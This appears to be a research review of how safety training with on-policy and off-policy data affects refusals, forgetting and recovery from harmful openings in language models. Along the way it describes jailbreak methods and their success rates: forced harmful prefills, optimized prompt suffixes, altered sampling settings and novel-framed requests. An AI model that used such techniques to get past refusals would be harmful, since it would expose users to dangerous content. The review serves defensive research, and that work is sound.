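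The measurements by Arora and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues are moderate evidence that models then behave worse. Results from robots and driving games are weak evidence about text and probably overstate the danger. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is simple and disturbances to the system die out by themselves, provided the learner's policy is also smooth and simple. With discrete actions such as tokens, the growth is at most polynomial.

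In the safety case, recovery also has to come before the model gives harmful content. A model that gives harmful instructions that work and then apologizes has already failed, so compounding over hundreds of tokens matters less than the few tokens after the model departs from the behavior it was trained on.

### What feedback on the student's own text adds

Recent theory identifies conditions under which training on the student's own departures helps, and others under which it doesn't.

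One condition under which the argument can hold is that the demonstrator makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an expert that, at each step, follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and a noise policy with probability $\eta$. The number of fixed demonstrations a student needs to match the good policy grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With 5% noise and 200 tokens, for instance, only about one demonstration in 28,500 is free of noise. If the student instead writes the text and queries the noisy expert at each step, the number of rounds it needs grows only as $T^2$.

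*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the on-policy algorithm in this comparison requires knowledge of how the expert is corrupted. Sriraman and colleagues remove that requirement when the good policy is deterministic and the noise is limited.

The experiments agree with the theory. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% noise in the expert's answers. The other was solving grade-school math problems, with a teacher that sampled very randomly. On-policy methods did much better than behavior cloning when the expert was noisy, and about equally well when it was clean. Noise in the expert could therefore explain why on-policy distillation often works better even when student and teacher share an architecture, where misspecification is a less natural explanation.

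In safety tuning, however, filtering the demonstrations with a guard model already removes much of the noise that matters, so there is less to gain from on-policy training.

On-policy data has a different advantage when many actions are equally good. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners that can represent the expert's value function (the expected outcome of each action) but may not be able to represent the expert's exact choices. They proved that such a learner can efficiently match the expert's performance if it can query the expert in states the learner itself reaches. No method can do this in general from recorded demonstrations alone without stronger assumptions.

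The experiments used four simple control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide and student networks as narrow as 2 units. Behavior cloning and DAgger both worked well at full width and got worse as the student shrank. The paper's own algorithm, which combines interaction with learned values, performed best at every width. DAgger is also interactive, so its decline shows that interaction alone didn't produce the benefit.

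Refusals fit this description, since there are many acceptable ways to decline a request and a small student needs only one. But on-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, which makes it closer to DAgger. Reinforcement learning with a safety score is closer to the value-based approach because it accepts any wording that scores well. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that in the extreme case where the reward is already known, imitation reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

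Other results count against on-policy training. Liu and colleagues show that common on-policy objectives, including those behind DAgger and standard on-policy distillation, can select the wrong student. In their example, a bad student often reaches a state that a good student would rarely reach but would handle very poorly. If training starts with the bad student, the good one scores worse on the bad student's rollouts, so the learner never switches to it. Their correction gives less weight to text that the student being evaluated would rarely write.

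They also compared two kinds of teacher feedback. When the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position, suitable algorithms reach the same optimal rate from teacher-written and student-written text. When the student sees only the probability of the token that appears, student-written text can require substantially more data than teacher-written text. From a low score for "Sure", the student can learn that the token was bad, but not that "I" would have been better. A response written by the teacher shows which tokens the teacher prefers.

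All of this assumes that the teacher gives good guidance on any response the student produces. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption often fails in practice. They compared standard on-policy distillation with a version that samples responses once from the student before training and reuses them. On math problems, the fixed responses worked better for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. The advantage tended to be larger when the two models' initial predictions of likely next tokens differed more (a correlation of −0.73 between agreement and advantage).

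Zhao and colleagues suggest that the student's fresh responses grew longer and drifted away from what the teacher would write, which made the teacher's feedback less reliable. In the two pairs where they compared them, the student's fixed responses also beat teacher-written ones. These results support training on text the student wrote, but not the stricter claim that the text must come from the current version of the student. In safety training, the corresponding risk is that a teacher given several sentences of compliance will predict more compliance.

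### From drift within a response to new prompts

All of these guarantees assume a fixed distribution of prompts. Rohatgi and colleagues, for example, draw prompts from the same distribution $\mu$ for demonstrations and evaluation. Foster, Sriraman, Viano, Liu and their colleagues likewise fix the distribution of starting states. In that setup, on-policy data corrects a mismatch in what follows the prompt, but not a mismatch in the prompts themselves.

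The size of this gap is easy to work out. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the trained model responds harmfully to prompt $x$, and let $\mu'$ be the distribution of prompts in use. If no prompt is more than $K$ times as likely under $\mu'$ as under $\mu$, then

$$\sum_x \mu'(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; K\sum_x \mu(x)\,h(x)$$

Suppose the model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts drawn from the training distribution. If an attacker sends only one type of request that made up 1% of that distribution, then $K = 100$ and the guarantee weakens to at most 10% harmful responses. If the attacker uses a jailbreak template that never occurred in training, no finite $K$ exists and there is no guarantee. The calculation is the same whether the training responses were on-policy or off-policy.

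Training on rollouts from the email request can teach the model how to recover after "Sure, here is how to get into the account." Those rollouts don't cover the same request written as a scene in a novel, unless someone adds that prompt. What the model learns may still carry over, but that depends on how neural networks generalize, which these theorems don't cover.

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the context for its next one, so on-policy training over several turns covers some contexts that single-turn demonstrations miss. But the user's messages still come from whatever distribution the developers chose.

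The fifth premise therefore needs support from elsewhere. An experiment can provide it by training two models on the same prompts, one with on-policy responses and one with off-policy responses, and testing both on kinds of prompts neither has seen. A method such as SDGO changes both the prompts and the responses, so its success could come from the prompts alone. A theoretical argument would have to explain how training on some prompts changes the model's behavior on others, for instance through how far training moves the model from its starting point.

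## How far training moves a model from where it started

Training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so teaching a model to refuse one set of requests can also weaken its arithmetic or alter its tone. A second argument for on-policy data is that it changes the model less for the same gain on the trained task. If so, the model should keep more of its other behavior, including what it learned from any earlier safety training.

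### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The average is over responses from $p$, so the divergence is large when $q$ gives very little probability to responses that $p$ often produces. A response that $p$ never produces adds nothing, however likely it is under $q$.

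SFT minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the distribution the training responses come from. The loss is high if the model gives low probability to any kind of response in the data, so training spreads the model's probability to cover them all.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own responses. The target is then

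$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Among responses with equal scores, this target keeps the starting model's proportions. A model can get a fairly low reverse KL by concentrating on one kind of response that the target favors and neglecting the rest.

Both of these divergences compare the model with a target. A separate divergence, between the old model and the new one, measures how far training has moved the model. It also has two directions, KL(new‖old) and KL(old‖new).

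### A model with two ways to refuse

Suppose a user asks a model for help breaking into an email account. The model refuses in its own style 30% of the time, refuses in a style typical of some other model 5% of the time, and complies 65% of the time. Training could end the compliance by making the refusals it already gives more likely or by teaching it to copy only the other model's style.

| | Own-style refusal | Foreign-style refusal | Compliance | KL(new‖old) |
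|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0 |
| After reweighting its own refusals | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 1.05 nats |
| After copying only the foreign style | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 nats |

Both new models always refuse, but the second has moved almost three times as far. For any new policy $q$ that always refuses, and an old policy $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{refuse})\big)-\log p(\text{refuse})$$

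The last term is $-\ln 0.35 = 1.05$, which no method can avoid. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the old ratio of six own-style refusals to one foreign-style refusal. Copying the foreign style adds $\ln 7 = 1.95$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove more generally in *RL's Razor* that sampling from a model and keeping only the successful responses gives, of all distributions that always succeed, the one with the smallest KL(new‖old).

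KL(old‖new) is infinite for both new models because each never does something the old model often did. If both instead comply 1% of the time, and the second also gives own-style refusals 1% of the time, the distances are 2.35 and 3.58 nats. The drop in compliance contributes 2.71 nats to each total, so much of the distance is the change that safety training is meant to make, and on-policy data can only reduce the rest. A model that complied 99% of the time would have to move at least 4.6 nats in KL(new‖old) to stop complying entirely, whatever data it trained on.

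Reinforcement learning with a score of 1 or 0 repeats the reweighting in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, it converges to the closest always-successful policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes a well-behaved family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form, so it gives reason to expect that language models will tend toward that policy but doesn't guarantee it.

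### Forgetting and distance in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning used only a success score, with no KL penalty. In math and chemistry, SFT used correct responses from stronger outside models.

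Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left performance on older ones almost unchanged. SFT reached comparable accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting of the older ones, especially in math. The older language tasks covered common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding, but none tested whether the model refused harmful requests.

To look for a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct label for an even image, so many distributions of labels were equally good. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognizing images of clothing. A curve based on KL(old‖new), measured on the new task's inputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). KL(new‖old) gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how much the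 parameters had changed reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the curve based on KL(old‖new) gave 0.71.

The best predictor was KL(old‖new), while the convergence proof concerns KL(new‖old). In the refusal example, keeping the old proportions minimizes both for a fixed share of refusals. But a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so the two directions could favor different solutions for a network.

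Unlike SFT, on-policy reinforcement learning trains on responses the current model writes, and it can make incorrect responses less likely. These differences could explain why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to separate the effects of the two differences on the chemistry questions.

| | Current model's responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on correct responses only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
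| Also pushes down incorrect responses | GRPO | SimPO |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt. The two on-policy methods had similar trade-offs and forgot less, while SimPO, a form of preference training, behaved like SFT. This is good evidence, at least for one model and one task, that the source of the responses mattered more than whether training used bad examples.

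In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which always-correct label distribution was closest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Sampling from the current model is therefore one way to find a solution close to the starting model, but off-policy data can do better if such a solution is already known.

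### When a narrower objective preserves more

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's responses raised its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Those tasks include two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but the averages don't separate the loss of safety from other losses.

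Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler method, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little. These ablations support the explanation that forgetting depends on the source of the training responses.

The result is surprising because forward KL, the SFT objective, spreads probability to cover everything in its target, so it might seem better at preserving old behavior. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, using a target with 75% of its probability in an "old" peak and 25% in a "new" one. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT did forget less. By the time the model had learned the new peak to a set level, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A single curve has to leave the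 old peak to reach the new one, and forward KL stretches it across both.

The order reversed when the model had two curves, one of them already near the old peak, and reverse KL now caused less forgetting. It moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the curve near the old peak largely unchanged, while forward KL also took probability from the old peak, reducing the overlap by 0.12. A language model with many separate skills is probably more like the two-curve case. But when Chen and colleagues put the new peak farther away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. A model that almost never refuses may start similarly far from the behavior that safety training targets.

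Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze a similar two-part model. Let $\beta_{\text{old}}$ be the share of probability the model gives to old behavior. If old and new behavior don't overlap and the training data contain only the new kind, the forward KL is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta_{\text{old}}}+\text{a term that does not depend on }\beta_{\text{old}}$$

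The SFT loss is smallest when the share of old behavior, $\beta_{\text{old}}$, is 0, so SFT removes the old behavior even if the model already represents it perfectly. Reverse KL avoids this collapse in this analysis, but its target includes a share of old behavior and the SFT target doesn't, so the comparison is partly between two different targets. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows old behavior, the loss is smallest at $\beta_{\text{old}}=\lambda$, so mixing in old examples also prevents the collapse.

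Neither model includes prompts. In a real network, a chemistry prompt and a harmful request call for different behavior, and forgetting happens because the same parameters produce both. The simulations illustrate how the objectives differ but can't predict how much a given fine-tuning run will reduce safety.

### Whether a fixed dataset can do the same

The oracle result and Chen and colleagues' experiments seem to conflict on fixed data. In principle, keeping only the starting model's successful responses gives the always-successful distribution closest to that model, so training on them should be almost ideal. Yet in the experiments, training on a set of such responses caused severe forgetting unless the set was refreshed each epoch.

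The likely reason is that a finite dataset does not keep acting like the distribution it came from. If a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on a fresh sample of its own responses, without filtering, the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

When a model trains on its own freshly sampled responses, the updates toward individual responses cancel out on average. If a filter keeps only correct responses, the remaining updates push the model toward being correct, and they vanish once it always succeeds. With a stored dataset, the updates stop canceling as soon as the model changes. SFT can then keep raising the probability of the specific sentences in the dataset long after the model has learned the task. Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt, a small fraction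 of what the model could have written.

Their measurements fit this explanation. For instruction following, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on its own stored responses moved it nearly as far from where it started as training on a larger model's responses did. KL(old‖new) was 52.4 with its own stored responses and 61.1 with the larger model's, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

Fixed data can work better if a successful reinforcement learning run produced it. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a new network on the outputs of one that had finished reinforcement learning, and the new network matched its teacher's trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained a model on responses saved throughout a GRPO run and found slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than with GRPO itself. This approach still requires the original run, but its data can be reused.

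Constantly refreshing the training data can itself cause forgetting. If every sampled response to a prompt receives the same score, GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt, so training stops reinforcing what the model has already mastered. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by saving successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to code, success rates ended an average of 12.4 points below their earlier peaks with the original order and 4.3 points below with shuffling. Shuffling also raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%.

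The original order gave higher final accuracy than shuffling in two of the six cases. Even so, the best schedule may combine fresh responses with some older successful ones. For a model that has just stopped complying with the email request, this would mean keeping some refusals of that request in the training data.

Distance doesn't explain all of the forgetting either. Across their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(old‖new) and the drop on other tasks. Training the same small Llama model on general knowledge with its own stored responses moved it less than training it with a larger model's responses (39.3 against 48.4), but caused a larger drop (34.6 points against 28.9).

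*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper exception. Its reinforcement learning model kept more of its old abilities than its SFT model, despite having a larger KL from the original model. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. However, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues began reinforcement learning from the SFT model and measured KL on the older tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The result is a reason to doubt that a single distance determines forgetting, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier fit.

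### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

A rival explanation is that text from another model teaches the student a style in which it reasons badly. Researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following mostly held up, but some models lost a lot of accuracy on math problems that require long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students, so imitating a weak teacher can't be the whole cause.

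The damage appeared shallow. Training on a small number of chat responses that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its math ability, even though those responses were unrelated to the benchmarks. Starting a response with some of the original model's text also helped. Such small interventions should not have worked if the knowledge had been lost. Recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when training updated all of its parameters.

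The student's perplexity on the training text only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of numbers written by another model had higher perplexity than its chat responses but did less harm, presumably because they contained no reasoning style to copy. This counts against using perplexity to measure risk, but it doesn't refute the distance-based account, because training on high-perplexity text can still leave a model close to its starting point on ordinary prompts.

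The effects of off-policy data can vary greatly with how closely the student matches the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Gemma student and a Qwen student, both trained on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Gemma student forgot much more broadly than the Qwen student, which beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

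Training on a teacher's style can also directly cause wrong answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier with two possible answers, each of which has several wordings. The classifier outputs the single highest-scoring wording. Suppose a teacher is always correct but strongly favors one wording of answer A, while its wording of answer B varies. SFT raises the score of the favored wording, partly in response to prompt features unrelated to which answer is correct. For some prompts where B is correct, the favored wording of A then scores higher than every wording of B, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Reward-based training treats all correct wordings alike. A model that starts with no preference among them never develops one, and in the paper's analysis it keeps perfect accuracy.

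The same mechanism could cause over-refusal when a teacher always declines with one stock sentence but helps in many different ways. However, Liang and colleagues' proof assumes that the representation of each prompt stays fixed, and fine-tuning a language model usually changes it.

### Mixing the two kinds of data

If text from other models causes the damage, replacing some of it with the model's own text should reduce the damage proportionally. A small experiment tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 6,000 ordinary prompts, such as questions about writing and math. The Llama model wrote some of the responses and stronger outside models wrote the rest, with Llama's share set at six levels from none to all. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100.

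Coherence and alignment ratings both rose roughly linearly with the share of training responses that came from the model itself. Coherence exceeded the original model's level only when that share was above half. Alignment never fell below its original level, even with none of the model's own responses, so the outside responses mainly reduced coherence. For example, some answers restarted halfway through.

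The evidence is weak. It comes from one very small model, a short training run and one automatic judge. The improvement in alignment was small, and seemed to come mainly from the model following the question more closely. The "on-policy" responses were also a fixed set that the model wrote before training. Since nothing filtered them for quality, their expected gradient was zero at the start of training, and the gain probably came from making the model's usual answers more consistent. The experiment didn't measure refusals or jailbreaks.

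### Preserving safety during later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, and even harmless data can weaken its refusals. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) addresses this by having the model write its own safety examples, both the requests and the answers. A guard model flags unsafe answers, and the method replaces them with safe ones. It then mixes the examples into the new training data, where they make up 10% of the total.

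Training on the model's own answers, with the unsafe ones revised, cut Llama 3's rate of harmful responses from 6.28% to 0.58%, averaged over five later tasks, with little effect on accuracy. Almost all of the improvement came from revising the unsafe answers rather than from using self-generated text alone. The rate was still 5.91% with the model's raw answers and 4.99% with the unsafe answers removed. Fang and colleagues also drew about half of the safety examples from these difficult cases when enough were available, although they usually made up less than 10% of what the model generated.

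The most useful examples were thus responses that the model would not have given to those requests unprompted. Aegis, an outside safety dataset, also did better than the raw self-generated data, at 3.62%. Another outside dataset, BeaverTails, raised the rate to 31.60%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to poor quality control. For OLMo 2, which was already much safer, the raw data worked almost as well as the revised data (0.55% versus 0.50%). A model's own responses seem to be enough to maintain good behavior but not to correct bad behavior, which takes better responses than the model gives unprompted.

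More safety data did not always help. When Llama 3 was trained on grade-school math, raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data added noise.

### Whether a small change is also a narrow one

Low forgetting helps when the aim is to leave other behavior unchanged, as in attempts by Fu and colleagues and others to reduce the safety tax. But safety training also needs to generalize to requests and attacks that aren't in the training set. A method that changes little else about the model might teach it to refuse only the prompts it was trained on.

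Work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broad misbehavior, gives the objection some support. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests several safeguards against this spread, including a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods and found that a KL penalty on alignment data did better than more sophisticated ones, though with a trade-off between alignment and the intended gain in capability. If a KL penalty can stop harmful behavior from generalizing, it might also stop the behavior taught by safety fine-tuning from generalizing.

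Off-policy data can teach a model something that generalizes beyond the training topic. After the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on GPT-4o's answers to medical ethics questions, its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4. GPT-4o also scored the answers, so part of the improvement may have come from the model's answers becoming more like GPT-4o's.

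The objection is weaker when the distance saved comes only from style. In the refusal example, both trained models refuse every time, and the extra 1.95 nats come from refusal wording unlike the model's own. That wording should not make the model more likely to refuse when a user sets the same request in a novel. Azarbal and colleagues also applied their penalty to alignment data, to keep behavior there from changing, whereas on-policy training tends to keep the change small on the prompts being trained.

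KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the training prompts, doesn't show whether the trained behavior generalizes to other prompts. Suppose a training prompt asks for help breaking into an email account. A model that refuses only that exact request and a model that refuses every request to break into an account can be equally far from the starting model on that prompt. Telling them apart requires testing them on other requests.

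## Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

Developers can teach a model to recover from a harmful opening without waiting for it to produce one. They supply the opening themselves and train the model to turn it into a refusal. This data is off-policy, but it covers situations that are missing from examples of perfect refusals. If it works as well as training on the model's own mistakes, the case for on-policy data is weaker.

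### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the pretrained models they came from, which had no safety training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$ of an answer $y$, they gave both models the instruction $x$ and the harmful text so far, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

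$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence between the chat model and the pretrained model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. After a few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model therefore predicts text much as the pretrained model would. In ordinary writing, instructions usually follow "Sure, here is how", so the chat model tends to continue with instructions.

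A low divergence late in a response is weak evidence on its own, because a long context can make the next token easy for any model to predict. Forcing the opening is a more direct test. The Llama chat model normally gave no harmful answers to these instructions, but 42.1% of its answers were harmful when the first 5 tokens came from a harmful answer, and 57.0% when the first 40 did. Forcing the response to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" had the opposite effect on the pretrained Llama model, reducing its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

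If $h$ is a harmful response and $h_1$ its first token, then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the product to zero by lowering only the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. Qi and colleagues explain why both standard methods tend to stop there. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, harmful openings become rare in the model's own responses as training succeeds, so few are left to penalize. Sampling from the current model can therefore leave the second factor high.

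A safe opening does not always keep the rest of a response safe. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a model after fine-tuning on harmful data. Among requests where the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, 9 out of 10 responses began with a refusal and then turned harmful. The paper's method therefore trains on the whole refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models often detect the harm in a response but continue it anyway. The researchers took the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through harmful responses. The harm was clearly readable from the model's internal state mainly at those tokens, and it became easier to read as the response grew longer. If the model already represents the harm, teaching it to stop may not take many examples.

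### Examples that turn from harm to refusal

In Qi and colleagues' remedy, each training example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. They give the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, then train it to continue with the refusal by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$. For the email request, the harmful opening and the refusal together might read "Step 1: Find the account I cannot fulfill your request." The harmful words are only context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

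They applied this to the Llama chat model using just 256 such triplets. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve normal behavior, they mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers. The attack success rates fell sharply:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
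| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training examples contained neither of the last two attacks, so the benefit extended beyond forced openings. However, the main comparison is with the model before this extra training, so some of the gain could come from the additional ordinary refusals.

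Preference training can also affect later tokens, because its rejected examples are often complete harmful responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of preference training suppressed the tokens of such responses about three times as much in total as the standard version did. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one. The paper links this to better resistance to forced openings.

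*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the early decision explicit. The model states its decision in a line before it replies, and safety training focuses on that line. The researchers overwrote the line and confirmed that it controls the reply. This approach is useful if the developer can protect the line, but an attacker who can overwrite it could also control the reply.

### Withdrawing an unsafe start

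A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer leaves the harmful part on the user's screen. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a special reset token. When the model produces it, the software shows the user only what follows. The model can still see the discarded text, which may help it write a safer response.

The training data came from an existing set of paired safe and unsafe responses. A guard model helped find a point where each unsafe response was already recognizably harmful. SFT trained the model to follow the text up to that point with the reset token and then the safe response. Preference training then favored resetting over finishing an unsafe response, and discouraged resetting after a safe start.

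SFT alone reduced unsafe responses only slightly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to reset gave unsafe responses to 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 5.3% for a model trained without resets, because it reset in only 0.2% of its responses. After preference training, it reset in 49.9% of its responses, and the unsafe rate was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% without resets. Here, the model therefore had to learn to use the reset token often, as well as train on harmful openings. Qi and colleagues got a much larger improvement from SFT, but they started with a model that already refused reliably.

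Although the training did not include attacks, forced openings succeeded against the Llama model only 2.6% of the time, down from 85.0%. Long automated prompts that resembled human-written jailbreaks still succeeded 37.0% of the time, down from 84.0%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that these prompts worked better because they were so unlike the training prompts. The model also reset after some safe openings, and users who made harmful requests waited an average of one second longer for the first visible word.

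*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when one toxic phrase appears in pages of good text, and instead lets the model go back to any point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified this to a command that deletes a given number of tokens. They also used the method to compare synthetic mistakes with real ones.

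### Covering bad states and sampling them

Like DAgger, recovery examples supply corrections in states the expert avoids. But DAgger takes those states from the learner's own runs, while in recovery examples someone else chooses them.

The earlier bound for mismatched prompts also applies to kinds of partial response, such as immediate compliance and gradual drift. If no kind is more than $K$ times as common in use as in training, the model's rate of failing to recover in use is at most $K$ times its rate in training. Training data covers the model's bad states if $K$ is finite. Sampling from the current model on the prompts it will see in use gives $K=1$ if the model writes its own openings. When an attacker forces the opening, the attacker decides which kinds occur, and training on rollouts that never begin harmfully provides no protection. Synthetic openings are also easier to collect.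 About 128 of Qi and colleagues' 256 examples begin harmfully in any one pass, while a model that opens harmfully 1% of the time would need about 12,800 rollouts to supply as many.

Sel and colleagues' results match this analysis. In the first stage of training, they inserted harmful passages into the model's own safe answers and taught it to delete them. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on responses the model generated during training, with another model judging violations and corrections. When the test also inserted harmful passages, attack success rates were similar after the first stage (3–6%) and the second (3–7%). On ordinary harmful requests, where the model made its own mistakes, the rate fell from 14–17% after the first stage to 1–2% after the second.

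The model improved mainly by correcting its mistakes rather than by making fewer. When Sel and colleagues blocked the delete command in the fully trained model, its failure rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% of a model trained by reinforcement learning without backtracking. This is probably because the reward was the same for a successful correction as for a response that needed none. The second stage also added a new kind of feedback and more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using real mistakes.

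*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that starts half of the safety-related training responses with a fixed opening of 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. The reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The current model writes the rest of the response and is trained only on that part, so it learns from on-policy recoveries that follow off-policy openings.

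After training with RECAP, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model gave safe responses to WildJailbreak prompts 88.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% after the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. On another benchmark, it gave helpful responses to harmless requests 91.9% of the time, compared with 78.0%. Neither test supplied an opening, so the training also helped when the model wrote its own opening.

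The source of the openings hardly mattered. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses to 90.7% of WildJailbreak prompts when the openings came from a Qwen-based model and 89.9% when they came from a small Llama model, compared with 80.7% without openings. Safe openings, however, gave worse results than no openings, probably because the model could earn the reward by continuing them. Giving every harmful request a flawed opening worked less well than giving one to half of them, because the model got no practice in starting safely when every request had one.

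Training on synthetic openings might still fail if the model learned to recover only from text that looked unlike its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice words inserted into their own responses. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences and never mistook its unaltered text for an insertion. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to identify it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer. Their return depended more on whether the insertion contradicted their preferences.

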